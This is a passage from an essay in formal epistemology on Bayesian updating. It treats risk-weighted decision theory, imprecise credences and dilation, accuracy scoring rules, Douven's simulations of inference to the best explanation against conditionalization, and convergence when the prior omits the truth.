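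| Generous lottery, safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| Generous lottery, risky | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 990.1 |
| Mean lottery, safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | 12.1 |
| Mean lottery, risky | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | 20 |

Many people choose the safe option in the generous lottery and the risky one in the mean lottery. Nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences, however they value money, because within each lottery tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options. Buchak's theory allows both. For example, the risky option in the generous lottery is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, slightly less than a guaranteed 1,000.

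### Turning down free information

Suppose this cautious person can find out for free, before choosing in the generous lottery, whether their ticket is one of the first 11. If it is, the risky option will be worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, so they will choose it over a sure 1,000. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Looking first therefore amounts to choosing the risky option, which they now value at 990.1. If they don't look, they can choose the safe option, which they value at 1,000, so they have a reason to decline the information. Good's theorem rules this out for people who maximize expected value, but it doesn't apply to this person.

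Buchak points out that relevant evidence can nearly always mislead you into choosing an option that turns out worse. Here, someone with ticket 1 would lose $1,000 by looking. For cautious people, the possible benefits of free evidence may not make up for this risk. They can avoid the problem by being resolute, which means carrying out the plan they judged best at the start even if they would now prefer something else. A resolute person could look at the ticket number and still take the safe option, so looking would neither harm nor help them.

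Buchak also suggested that turning down free evidence might make sense in practical life but not for someone who only wants accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that caution can justify it for such a person too. They first need a new inaccuracy score, because the Brier score doesn't suit cautious people. A doctor with credence 0.4 in illness and r(x) = x² would calculate a risk-weighted Brier penalty of 0.288 for her own credence and 0.25 for a credence of 0.5, so she would want to move to 0.5 without any new evidence. For this r, they divide the Brier score of a credence x by the larger of x and 1 − x. The penalties become 0.48 for a credence of 0.4 and 0.50 for a credence of 0.5, so the doctor no longer prefers 0.5.

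In their example, your credence in some claim is 0.65, and a piece of evidence is equally likely to raise it to 0.7 or lower it to 0.6. With the new score, your risk-weighted penalty is 0.455 if you avoid the evidence and 0.470 if you look at it and conditionalize. They prove that such cases exist for every smooth function r that lies below r(x) = x and any updating rule that meets a few mild conditions. They leave open whether this makes avoiding evidence reasonable or Buchak's kind of caution unreasonable.

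The need for a new score also limits the dominance argument. Pettigrew and Briggs's theorem doesn't calculate expected utility, but it requires a strictly proper score, which suits only people who are neutral about risk.

### The best plan and the best response

If a cautious doctor compares whole updating plans before the test, conditionalizing is usually not the best one, as Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020) show in *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*. The patient example illustrates this, with r(x) = x² and the new score:

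| Plan | Ill, positive | Not ill, positive | Ill, negative | Not ill, negative | Risk-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize (0.6 or 0.2) | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Best plan (0.7 or 0.3) | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.42 |

For a cautious person, the best plan is to move to 0.7 after a positive result and 0.3 after a negative one, because this reduces the worst possible penalty from 0.80 to 0.70. In other cases, the best plan is to ignore the evidence. For example, if conditionalizing would take you to 0.7 or 0.8 with equal probability, the best plan is to stay at 0.75.

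Once the result is known, conditionalizing has the lower risk-weighted penalty. After a positive result, only two cells remain, and their credences rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. A credence of 0.6 in illness then has a penalty of 0.48, compared with 0.494 for a credence of 0.7. After a negative result, the penalties are 0.32 for a credence of 0.2 and 0.334 for a credence of 0.3. Conditionalizing is therefore the best response to either result, even though it isn't the best plan beforehand. Expected utility theory rules out this pattern because it implies the sure-thing principle, which doesn't hold in Buchak's theory.

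Campbell-Moore and Salow think the doctor should conditionalize, mainly because of what happens in the Allais lotteries. Suppose you plan what to choose if you learn that your ticket is one of the first 11. The best plan is to take the safe option in the generous lottery and the risky one in the mean lottery. But once you know your ticket is one of those 11, the two lotteries offer the same choice, so you have no reason to treat them differently and will have to abandon the plan in one of them. People who are cautious in Buchak's way therefore can't be generally required to carry out the plans they judged best beforehand. Campbell-Moore and Salow see no reason to make an exception for plans about beliefs, because an idealized account of updating would include a point at which the doctor knows the result but hasn't yet responded to it, and conditionalizing looks best at that point.

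Defenders of resolute choice will reply that you should stick to your plan in both lotteries, and that the doctor should likewise move to 0.7. Campbell-Moore and Salow find resolute choice implausible but don't argue against it in detail. The reply has some merit, because a doctor who conditionalizes can predict before the test that they will do worse by their own standards, with a penalty of 0.44 instead of 0.42.

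Another objection is that rescaling the remaining credences may assume what the calculation is meant to show, as with Leitgeb and Pettigrew's argument. Using the original credences of 0.3 and 0.2 gives the same answer if r is a power of x, as in most examples in the literature, but may not for other functions. Campbell-Moore and Salow reply that the unscaled calculation then has strange results. For instance, someone might plan to refuse a favorable bet on a coin if there is a 50% chance that a friend will offer it, but plan to accept the same bet if the chance is 90%. They also describe a way to rescale r instead of the credences, which again supports conditionalizing, though they aren't sure that it avoids the objection.

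The choice of method matters more for cautious people than for people who are neutral about risk. For example, Gallow gives a fixed score to the cells ruled out by the evidence, and the size of that score can change which credence is best for a cautious person. The lottery argument is a good reason to doubt that cautious people must follow their best plans, but the positive case for conditionalizing depends on how they should treat possibilities they have ruled out.

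### Credences represented by sets

*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) uses two coins to introduce the view that some evidence is too unspecific to support an exact credence. You know that the first coin is fair, but you know only that the second has a chance of landing heads between 0.05 and 0.95. A credence of 0.5 in heads seems right for the first coin. James Joyce argues that having the same credence for the second would mean acting as if you had reason to rule out every other chance. On his view, a set of probability functions should represent your opinion about the second coin, with at least one function for each value from 0.05 to 0.95. Philosophers call such an opinion an imprecise credence.

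The usual way to update an imprecise credence is to condition each member of the set on the evidence. Suppose a doctor trusts the test in the patient example but knows only that between 10% and 40% of patients have the disease. A positive result multiplies each member's odds by 2.25, so the doctor's credence in illness moves from the range 0.1–0.4 to the range 0.2–0.6.

This rule works badly when someone starts in complete ignorance. If the set of prior credences contains every value strictly between 0 and 1, so does the updated set, no matter how many positive results arrive. Moss (2022) tries to solve this problem, known as belief inertia, and several other puzzles in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*.

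### Dilation

Conditioning each member can also make your credences less precise. Let A be the claim that a fair coin landed heads, and let B be an unrelated claim about which you know nothing, so your credence in B covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the truth about both tells you either that A and B have the same truth value or that they differ. For a member of the set with credence b in B,

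P(same) = 0.5b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5

P(A | same) = 0.5b / 0.5 = b

P(A | differ) = 0.5(1 − b) / 0.5 = 1 − b

Since b can be anything from 0 to 1, your credence in A widens from exactly 0.5 to the whole range, whichever answer you get. This is called dilation. Roger White used a similar example in 2010 to object to imprecise credences, since it seems absurd that your friend's answer should make you lose your confidence that the coin had an even chance of landing heads.

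Dilation can also lead you to pay to avoid free information. Suppose you judge each option by the lowest expected value that any member of your set gives it, and someone offers you a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if A is true. Before you hear from your friend, every member values the purchase at 0.10, so you would buy. After either answer, some members give A a credence near 0, so the lowest value is close to −0.40 and you would decline. You can foresee this, so you would pay up to 0.10 to stop your friend from speaking. Good's theorem still holds for each member taken alone, but it doesn't prevent this result because your choices don't follow any single member.

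One reply is that dilation is the right response to this evidence. Once you know that A and B have the same truth value, you must have the same credence in both. If you kept a credence of 0.5 in A, you would have to adopt 0.5 in B as well, whichever answer your friend gave. It would be odd if comparing B with a coin toss could settle your opinion about a subject you know nothing about. Joyce defends dilation along these lines.

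This reply explains the change in belief but not the reluctance to listen. Defenders of imprecise credences can attribute the reluctance to the cautious decision rule. A more permissive rule allows any choice that is best according to some member, so you may still buy the ticket after hearing the answer. But you may also decline it, so the rule doesn't guarantee that listening is harmless. Alternatively, you could resolve in advance to buy the ticket whatever your friend says. This plan is worth 0.10 according to every member, and no other plan has a higher minimum. As with Buchak's theory, the best plan conflicts with the choice that looks best afterwards, and sticking to the plan would remove the conflict.

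Each member also satisfies Reflection under dilation, since b and 1 − b average to 0.5, although the set as a whole can seem to violate it because you know now that your credence in A will soon be imprecise. Your later opinions also include whether A and B match, and as a whole they are identical to your present opinions conditional on what you learn about that. Molinari argues in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences* (2024) that people who are certain they will conditionalize should defer to their future imprecise credences. Dilation is compatible with deference if deference applies to a person's whole set of opinions, and not just to their credence in A.

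### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational credences must be precise, because people with imprecise ones can pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose your credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers you a bet in which you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. Whatever you decide, they then immediately offer you a second bet, in which you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

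A person with an exact credence c who maximizes expected value never refuses both bets, because at least one always has positive expected value. The first is worth 15 − 25c dollars, which is positive if c is below 0.6, and the second is worth 25c − 10 dollars, which is positive if c is above 0.4. But across the credences in your set, the value of the first bet ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of the second from −$7.50 to $10. If you consider each bet separately, the cautious rule requires you to refuse both, and the permissive rule allows you to.

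You could avoid the problem by acting on the midpoint of the range, 0.45, but then you would bet just like someone with a precise credence. You could also follow a rule against refusing the second bet if you have refused the first. Elga objects that the first bet is gone by then and doesn't affect what the second one pays, so having refused it should make no difference to whether you accept the second.

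Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that Elga's requirements on sequences of choices are too strong. If you know that both bets are coming, you can see that refusing both is worse than accepting both. If you don't know about the second bet, your first refusal isn't a mistake you could have foreseen. Moss argues that our judgments about such cases are more complicated than Elga suggests, since a person might lean towards H when refusing the first bet and then reasonably change their mind. This resembles Christensen's response to Lewis's betting argument. Elga's example shows that defenders of imprecise credences need an account of how earlier choices constrain later ones, but not that they can't provide one. Schoenfield notes that no agreed decision theory distinguishes how people with imprecise credences would act from how people with precise ones would.

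### Scoring imprecise credences

Schoenfield proves that, under some modest conditions, accuracy can't explain why anyone should have imprecise credences. The accuracy score must give every state of opinion a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect, and must change continuously as a precise credence changes. It must also leave no precise or imprecise state made up of coherent credences dominated. This last condition is natural for people who think each such state is the right response to some possible evidence.

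Take any imprecise credence that a coin will land heads, and suppose it scores 0.7 for accuracy if the coin does. In that case, the scores of precise credences run continuously from 0 to 1, so one of them also scores 0.7. If the two scored differently when the coin lands tails, the lower-scoring one would be dominated. They must therefore be equally accurate however the coin lands. Someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the imprecise credence, so it can't be required.

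Measuring accuracy without numbers doesn't help with the mystery coin. Schoenfield assumes that accuracy in this simple case depends only on your credences and the truth values. The range from 0.05 to 0.95 is then as accurate if the coin lands heads as if it lands tails, and the same is true of a credence of 0.5. If either were more accurate than the other in one case, it would be more accurate in both and would dominate the other. By the same reasoning, accuracy can't require a credence of 0.5 even for a coin you know is fair. Schoenfield concludes that people who base all epistemic norms on accuracy and want to keep the requirement to match known chances should deny that imprecise credences like these are permissible. Imprecise credences could still be rational for some other reason.

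Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that standard accuracy-based approaches allow people to switch rationally between precise and imprecise credences without new evidence. They propose a different approach, on which it is always irrational to become imprecise arbitrarily but can be rational to become precise arbitrarily.

In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved the related result that no continuous, real-valued score for imprecise credences is strictly proper. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version to argue that Joyce can't both base rationality on accuracy and represent beliefs by sets.

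Konek (2019) responds in *IP Scoring Rules* that a good score should leave some imprecise credences dominated. He distinguishes two aims, which are to avoid error by keeping accurate credences in the set and to pin down the truth by excluding inaccurate ones. His score gives the first aim a weight of α:

penalty = α × (lowest score of any member) + (1 − α) × (highest score of any member)

If the members' scores are Brier scores and α = 0.7, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 has a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 whether or not the claim is true. A precise credence of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25, so the range dominates it. If α is 0.5 or less, only precise credences are undominated.

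Konek admits that this formula is too simple, but it shows that caring about accuracy can favor imprecision. It doesn't support the original reason for imprecision, because the penalty for a credence of 0.5 is the same whether you know the coin is fair or know almost nothing about it. With α = 0.7, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore beats 0.5 even for the fair coin, and for the mystery coin it also beats the range from 0.05 to 0.95, which has a penalty of about 0.27. Konek accepts that people with the same evidence may have different ranges because they weigh the two aims differently. This departs significantly from Joyce's view that the evidence determines the range. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* also stresses that only some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule favor imprecision.

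Konek's later paper, *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (2023), develops a more general family of scores. Konek aims to find, for every coherent imprecise state, a score under which that state is undominated and every incoherent state is dominated, but reports only partial success. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh and colleagues (2025) avoid the impossibility results in a different way, by choosing at random how to turn a forecaster's set into a decision. For instance, the person using the forecast might average the set's members or prepare for the worst case. They show that forecasters then have an incentive to report their sets truthfully.

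Conditioning each member can also raise or lower accuracy under Konek's simple score, depending on α. In the dilation example, your credence in A spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1, which has a penalty of 1 − α whether or not A is true. If α is 0.7, the penalty is 0.30, so your credence in A would be more accurate in every case if you ignored your friend and stayed at 0.5. If α is 0.8, the penalty is 0.20, and dilating is more accurate in every case.

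## Rival updating rules tested by simulation

The theorems in earlier sections compare conditionalization with every other rule, while a computer simulation compares it with a few rivals in a world where the programmer knows the truth. The philosopher Igor Douven has run many such simulations, and conditionalization often loses, usually to a rule that gives extra credence to hypotheses that explain the evidence well.

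### A bonus for the best explanation

Inference to the best explanation means believing whichever hypothesis would best explain what you observed. If you find a dirty plate in the kitchen one morning, you conclude that a housemate had a midnight snack, not that a burglar stopped to eat. Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, points out that Bayesians can accommodate much of this by giving better explanations a higher prior probability, or by treating the evidence as more likely if those explanations are true.

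Van Fraassen sketched a rule that goes further, in order to criticize it, and Douven later made it precise. You multiply each hypothesis's credence by the probability it gives the new evidence, as a Bayesian would. You then add a bonus, c, to the hypothesis that best explains all the evidence so far, and rescale:

new P(H) = [P(H) P(E | H) + bonus for H] / [sum of the same expression over all the hypotheses]

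Hypotheses that tie for best share the bonus. If c is 0, the rule is the same as conditionalizing.

Suppose a bag contains eleven coins, whose chances of landing heads are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. You draw one at random and toss it. The best explanation is the coin whose chance of heads is closest to the proportion of heads you have seen, and c is 0.05. If the first toss lands heads, the bonus goes to the coin that always lands heads, and your credence in that coin rises from 1/11 to

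(1/11 + 0.05) / (0.5 + 0.05) = 0.26

Conditionalizing would give 0.18. If the second toss lands tails, your credence in that coin falls to 0 and the bonus moves to the fair coin. Your credence in the fair coin is then 0.28, compared with 0.15 for a Bayesian.

Taken literally, this way of choosing the best explanation can give the bonus to a hypothesis that the evidence has refuted. After 24 heads and one tail, the proportion of heads is 0.96, which is closer to 1 than to 0.9, so the bonus goes to the hypothesis that the coin can't land tails. Giving the bonus to the hypothesis that makes the evidence most likely would avoid this.

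Douven (2020) reports evidence in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning* that people update in a similar way. In an experiment he ran with Jonah Schupbach, people watched ten balls drawn from one of two urns and judged which urn they came from. Their ratings of how well each urn explained the draws helped predict their credences, even after accounting for the correct probabilities. In a later analysis, participants who gave explanation more weight tended to be more accurate.

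### The price of a sure loss

Van Fraassen objected that Lewis's bookie can exploit anyone who plans to follow this rule. Douven replied that people also knowingly lose money when they eat at a restaurant, and that what they get in return can be worth the cost.

He has also suggested keeping the explanationist's posteriors but reaching them by conditionalizing from a different prior. Pettigrew uses an urn example to show what is wrong with this. The urn contains either two violet balls and one green one, or the reverse. If you start with equal credence in each, drawing a violet ball should raise your credence in "mostly violet" to 2/3. A bonus of 0.1 raises it to 0.72 instead. A prior that gave this result by conditionalizing, and the matching result for a green ball, would conflict with the known chances. For example, your credence in drawing violet from the mostly violet urn might have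 to be 0.72, although you know that only two of its three balls are violet. Switching to this prior without new evidence would also expose you to a sure loss.

Douven's other reply is harder to dismiss, because it depends on what the explanationist gets in return.

### Faster but less accurate

Douven simulated 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each of the eleven coins. A Bayesian and an explanationist with a bonus of 0.05 both started with equal credence in every coin and updated after each toss. Douven recorded when each first had a credence above 0.9 in the true coin, and when that credence went above 0.9 and stayed there.

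The explanationist was faster by both measures. For every coin, it most often passed 0.9 around the 100th toss, while the Bayesian's most common time was usually much later. The difference was statistically significant for every coin tested except the one with a 0.1 chance of heads. For the coin that always lands heads, Douven reports that the Bayesian needed 23 tosses and the explanationist 14, though the formula gives 22 and 12.

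However, the bonus often goes to a false hypothesis. A fair coin has only about a 25% chance of landing heads exactly five times in ten, so after ten tosses the wrong hypothesis gets the bonus about three times out of four. Averaged over all 500 tosses, the explanationist had a worse Brier score than the Bayesian for most of the coins, although none of these differences was statistically significant.

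In an earlier study (2013), Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tosses for each coin and counted how often each rule was more accurate at five checkpoints. The explanationist won most often at every checkpoint, but its wins tended to be narrow and its losses large, as Pettigrew discusses in a blog post, *Accuracy and explanation* (2020). Douven argued that someone might reasonably care more about being more accurate most of the time than about expected accuracy.

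The patient example shows why counting how often a rule is more accurate is a poor test. After a positive result, one doctor conditionalizes and moves to 0.6, while another moves to 0.8. The second doctor is more accurate whenever the patient is ill, which is 60% of the time, but has a worse average Brier score (0.28 versus 0.24). Moving to complete certainty that the patient is ill would also beat conditionalizing 60% of the time. Pettigrew compares this to a drug that is equally likely to have a very small benefit, a small benefit or a disastrous harm. The drug helps in most cases, but it would be unreasonable to take it.

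### What a simulation can show against a theorem

Greaves and Wallace proved that conditionalizing has the lowest expected inaccuracy, as calculated from your own prior. A simulation makes the same comparison only if it draws the true hypothesis with the probabilities your prior assigns and averages a strictly proper score. Given enough runs, conditionalizing is bound to win under these conditions, so another rule can win only if the simulation draws the true hypothesis differently or measures success in some other way.

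We can see the effect of the draw after a single toss. The table shows the expected Brier score, summed over the eleven hypotheses, for people who start with equal credence in each coin:

| Coins the simulation uses | Bayesian | Explanationist, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven equally often | 0.873 | 0.879 |
| Only those that always land the same way | 0.764 | 0.631 |
| Only the fair coin | 0.945 | 0.978 |

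The explanationist does much better in the second row, because after one toss the bonus always goes to the true coin. But a Bayesian who knew that only these two coins were in use would be certain of the right one after one toss and get a perfect score of 0. So the explanationist beats conditionalizing from a prior that doesn't fit the simulation, but not conditionalizing in general.

Douven objects that the accuracy argument covers only the next update, and that it relies on credences you are about to give up. He also says that expected accuracy may not match actual accuracy. Pettigrew answers the first point by extending the theorem to any number of updates. However you weight accuracy at different times, conditionalizing still has the highest expected accuracy, calculated from your prior. On expected versus actual accuracy, he says that we choose a painkiller by the pain we expect it to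 leave us with, even though we care about the actual pain, because expected value is the best guide we have when we don't know the outcome.

For people who reject expected value, Pettigrew turns to the dominance argument. If you plan to use the explanationist rule, conditionalizing from some other prior gives better total accuracy in every case. According to his blog post, you can choose this prior to fit the known chances, and the new strategy then has better expected accuracy whichever coin is being tossed. This doesn't contradict Douven's results, because the Bayesian and the explanationist in his simulations start with the same prior. But the dominance argument counts the accuracy of the prior as well as the posteriors, while Douven's simulations score only the posteriors, so someone who cares only about later accuracy could resist the argument.

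### Acting at a fixed threshold

Speed is valuable in its own right if you have to act. Douven suggests that any researcher would want to be ready to announce a new treatment before a Bayesian competitor. Pettigrew replies that terrible rules also do well on Douven's measure of speed. Under one such rule, you ignore the first nine tosses, become certain after the tenth that the coin's chance of heads equals the proportion of heads so far, and never change your mind again. If you ever reach the truth, you do so at the tenth toss, well before the typical Bayesian or explanationist. But if the coin is fair, you will be wrong forever about three times out of four.

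Pettigrew also objects to making both sides wait to act until their credence reaches 0.9. In a game that gives 1 point for naming the right hypothesis and takes away 1 point for naming a wrong one, a Bayesian would want to answer as soon as a credence rose above 0.5. Losing because you had to wait for 0.9 would be weak evidence about your credences. Douven's version has more complicated scoring but imposes the same 0.9 threshold.

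Douven's most elaborate simulation is set in an intensive care unit. A patient has one of eleven conditions, and the condition determines the chance that each test comes back positive. One test result arrives per unit of time, while the patient's risk of death rises. The doctor treats the patient as soon as the doctor's credence in one hypothesis about the condition is above 0.9. The right treatment lowers the risk of death, and a wrong one usually raises it.

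Each run began with 200 doctors. A quarter conditionalized, a quarter used the explanationist rule, and the rest used one of two other rules that reward every hypothesis according to how well it explains the evidence. The non-Bayesians started with random bonuses between 0 and 0.25. After each doctor had treated 100 patients, the half whose patients had the best survival rates stayed and were each copied once. Douven repeated this for 100 generations and ran the whole simulation 100 times.

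No Bayesians remained at the end of any run. The explanationist rule was the most common survivor, with an average bonus of only about 0.01. Its users saved about 14 more patients per 10,000 than users of one of the two other rules, and about 24 more than users of the second. When Douven changed how the risk of death rises over time, a different explanation-based rule did best, but the Bayesians still died out. He concludes that the best rule depends on the situation, and that being able to adjust the bonus is an advantage.

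Pettigrew's objection to fixed thresholds seems to apply here too. Suppose an untreated patient has a 0.5 risk of death, which the right treatment would reduce to 0.25 and a wrong one would raise to 0.75. Treating is better than doing nothing once the doctor's credence in a condition is above 0.5, though it may be worth waiting for more tests, depending on how quickly the risk is rising. Douven chose a threshold of 0.9 because studies have found that physicians act when their confidence passes a threshold, and he suggests that long-term side effects could justify such a high one. But his simulation ignores side effects and scores doctors only on whether patients survive.

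A small bonus gets a doctor to 0.9 sooner, much as lowering the threshold would. A Bayesian could lower the threshold without changing any credences. A Bayesian who knew how the simulation generates patients, and who always chose the treatment and timing with the best expected survival, could not do worse on average than any of the other doctors, because each of their rules is one of the ways of turning test results into treatments that the Bayesian chooses between. Working out the best timing would be difficult, though, so a well-tuned bonus might still be a useful shortcut for people who have to use a fixed threshold.

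### Groups that average their credences

In *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting*, Douven and Wenmackers (2017) extended the comparison to groups. Each member of a group gathers evidence about the same unknown chance, such as the bias of a coin, and updates their credences on that evidence. The members then learn each other's credences, and each adopts the average of their own and those of everyone whose opinions are close enough to theirs. They repeat this cycle many times. Douven and Wenmackers tried eleven sizes of bonus, from 0 to 1, and eleven definitions of "close enough".

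According to Pettigrew, for every chance except 0.1 and 0.9, some version of the explanationist rule led to a lower average Brier score than conditionalizing did under any definition of closeness. A single version did so for every chance except 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. Douven and Wenmackers concluded that in a social setting the explanationist rule is better by every reasonable standard of accuracy.

Pettigrew replies that the Bayesians in this study conditionalize only on their own evidence. When they learn what other people think, they have to average, which a Bayesian wouldn't do. Averaging summarizes a group's opinion, but another person's credence is also evidence of what that person has seen.

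The urn example shows how much evidence averaging can lose. Suppose you and a friend each draw a violet ball from your own urn, and you know the two urns have the same contents. You each become 2/3 confident that the urns are mostly violet, and averaging leaves you there. But conditionalizing on both draws would give (2/3)² / [(2/3)² + (1/3)²], or 0.8. A bonus of 1/3 would take each of you to 0.8 before you averaged. In this case the bonus makes up for the lost evidence, and something similar may explain the explanationists' success in the simulations.

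Inferring everyone's evidence from their credences may be too much work, so Pettigrew suggests taking the geometric mean of the credences instead of the ordinary average. He cites a theorem by Jean Baccelli and Rush Stewart that this is equivalent to conditionalizing on everyone's evidence if they all started with the same prior. But this works only if people share their credences about the draws as well as about the urns. If you and your friend share only your credences of 2/3 in "mostly violet", the geometric mean is still 2/3. Multiplying your odds of 2 to 1 by your friend's would give the correct odds of 4 to 1, but in later cycles it would count the same evidence twice. Real groups may therefore find it hard to do what Pettigrew recommends, and Douven and Wenmackers's result is still relevant to a group that can only average.

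### More recent simulations

Douven still argues, in the 2025 revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Abduction* (2011), that getting to the truth faster might outweigh the risk of a sure loss. Trpin and Pellert found similar results in a new setting. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, they simulated people who are only partly certain how each coin toss landed. An explanationist version of Jeffrey's rule gave a high credence to the coin's true bias more often than Jeffrey's rule did.

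De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025), in *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, used simulated asset prices instead of coins. They estimated the parameters of the model that had generated the prices, using several rules that combine Bayesian posteriors with measures of explanatory quality. These rules usually did better than conditionalizing, although the results depended on the circumstances and on how they measured success. They started with equal credence in every set of parameters because they had no sensible way to choose another prior, and they suggest that explanatory quality may supply extra information. If so, their results may show a weakness in that prior rather than in conditionalization.

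Bartoš's master's thesis, *Coherence-Based Belief Revision in Evolutionary Computing* (2026), tested seven rules in an evolutionary contest like Douven's, scoring them on both speed and accuracy in identifying a coin's bias. The explanationist rule dominated in seven of the ten conditions. In the other three, the winners were rules that favor hypotheses that fit together with the evidence. Conditionalization never survived to the last generation. But the coin's true bias was fixed within each condition, so selection could favor whichever rule suited that bias. The expected-accuracy theorem doesn't guarantee that conditionalization will win such a contest, because for a Bayesian who starts with equal credence in every bias, the theorem concerns average accuracy across all the biases.

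## When the true hypothesis is missing from the prior

In Douven's coin simulations, the Bayesian's hypotheses always included the coin's true bias. Outside a simulation, nobody can count on that. A Bayesian who gives the true hypothesis even a little prior credence will eventually predict almost as well as someone who knew the truth, but one whose prior leaves it out may become nearly certain of something false.

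### Convergence and merging of opinion

The two doctors from the earlier example start with credences of 0.4 and 0.01 that a patient is ill. Suppose they can repeat the test, with independent errors each time. Each positive result multiplies both doctors' odds of illness by 2.25, and each negative result multiplies them by 0.375. An ill patient tests positive 75% of the time, so 20 tests might give 15 positives. The first doctor's credence is then above 0.99 and the second's is 0.93. After 30 positives in 40 tests, both are above 0.999.

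David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. Its main condition, as Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) explain in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, is that your prior must give positive probability to everything that has positive probability under the true hypothesis. A prior meets this condition if it contains a "grain of truth", meaning positive credence in the true hypothesis itself. If you then conditionalize, your credences about all future events will converge on the true probabilities, with probability one under the true hypothesis. For similar reasons, two people who agree about what is possible will end up agreeing about the future, however different their priors were.

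The logarithmic score shows why a grain of truth is enough. If your prior credence in the true hypothesis is a, the probability you give to any series of results is at least a times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. Your total logarithmic penalty can therefore exceed that of someone who knew the truth by at most ln(1/a). If the patient is ill, this limit is about 0.9 for the first doctor and 4.6 for the second. Because the excess is limited, you can't keep making large errors forever, so your predictions have to improve.

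The theorem puts no limit on how long this improvement takes, and it doesn't apply to a doctor who is certain from the start that the patient is healthy. Considering every hypothesis can't guarantee a grain of truth either, as Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s. Suppose you predict coin tosses with a method that a computer could follow. Someone else can run your method and write down a sequence by always choosing a result to which you gave a credence of at most 1/2. The sequence follows a definite rule, but you will never learn to predict it.

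### Conclusions that depend on the prior

Two people can conditionalize on the same evidence and make very different predictions. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in a row. Someone who started with equal credence in every possible chance of heads will have a credence of 10/11 that the next toss will land heads, while someone who started with equal credence in every possible sequence of ten tosses will have a credence of 1/2.

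The philosopher Colin Howson thought Bayesians could accept this and still solve the problem of induction, which is how to justify inferences from what we have observed to what we haven't. He compared conditionalization to deductive logic. A valid argument shows what follows from its premises without showing that the premises are justified. Similarly, in his view, conditionalization shows how to revise a prior, and the prior needs no justification.

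De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, argues that this separation fails. To guide anyone's reasoning, conditionalization has to be a narrow-scope norm, which takes the prior as given and requires a particular posterior. But conditionalizing means changing your prior only as much as the evidence forces you to, and it is hard to see why you should keep so much of a prior that is mere prejudice. Greaves and Wallace's theorem also relies on the prior. It recommends the posteriors with the highest expected accuracy according to the prior, so it gives them no authority if the prior has none. De Canson concludes that Bayesians must either justify their priors or stop treating conditionalization as the logic of induction. Frank Ramsey did the latter, and judged habits of reasoning by how often they lead to true beliefs.

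The convergence theorems partly answer de Canson's objection, because the choice of prior matters less and less as evidence accumulates, provided that everyone's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the truth some positive probability. But that is a substantial assumption about the prior. The objection therefore seems right about anyone who has to act before enough evidence has accumulated, or whose prior may leave out the truth.

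### Two false hypotheses about a coin

Suppose a coin is fair, but you consider only two hypotheses, that its chance of landing heads is 0.2 and that it is 0.7. You toss it 100 times and get 50 heads. The evidence has multiplied the odds in favor of 0.7 by

(0.7 × 0.3)⁵⁰ / (0.2 × 0.8)⁵⁰ ≈ 800,000

You are now practically certain that the chance of heads is 0.7, after seeing heads exactly half the time. If you had instead kept fixed weights of 0.4 on the first hypothesis and 0.6 on the second, your credence in heads would have been 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.5 on every toss, which is correct.

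The posterior favors 0.7 because that hypothesis is closer to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the extra logarithmic penalty you should expect if you predict with a hypothesis instead of the true chances. For a fair coin and a hypothesis that gives heads a chance of q, it is

0.5 ln(0.5 / q) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / (1 − q))

| Credence in heads | Average logarithmic penalty per toss | Divergence from the fair coin | Average Brier score |
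|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.780 | 0.087 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.25 |

Conditionalizing multiplies each hypothesis's credence by the probability it gave the data. The hypothesis's total penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. The gap of 0.136 per toss therefore adds up to 13.6 after 100 tosses, which multiplies the odds in favor of the hypothesis with the smaller penalty by e^13.6, or about 800,000. The total gap keeps growing with more tosses, so with a finite list of false hypotheses, the posterior concentrates on the one with the smallest divergence.

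That hypothesis may not be the best one for your purposes. Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.1 and you consider only 0.001 and 0.25. The 0.001 hypothesis has the better (lower) average Brier score, 0.100 compared with 0.113. But it takes a large logarithmic penalty whenever the coin lands heads, so conditionalizing will make you certain of 0.25.

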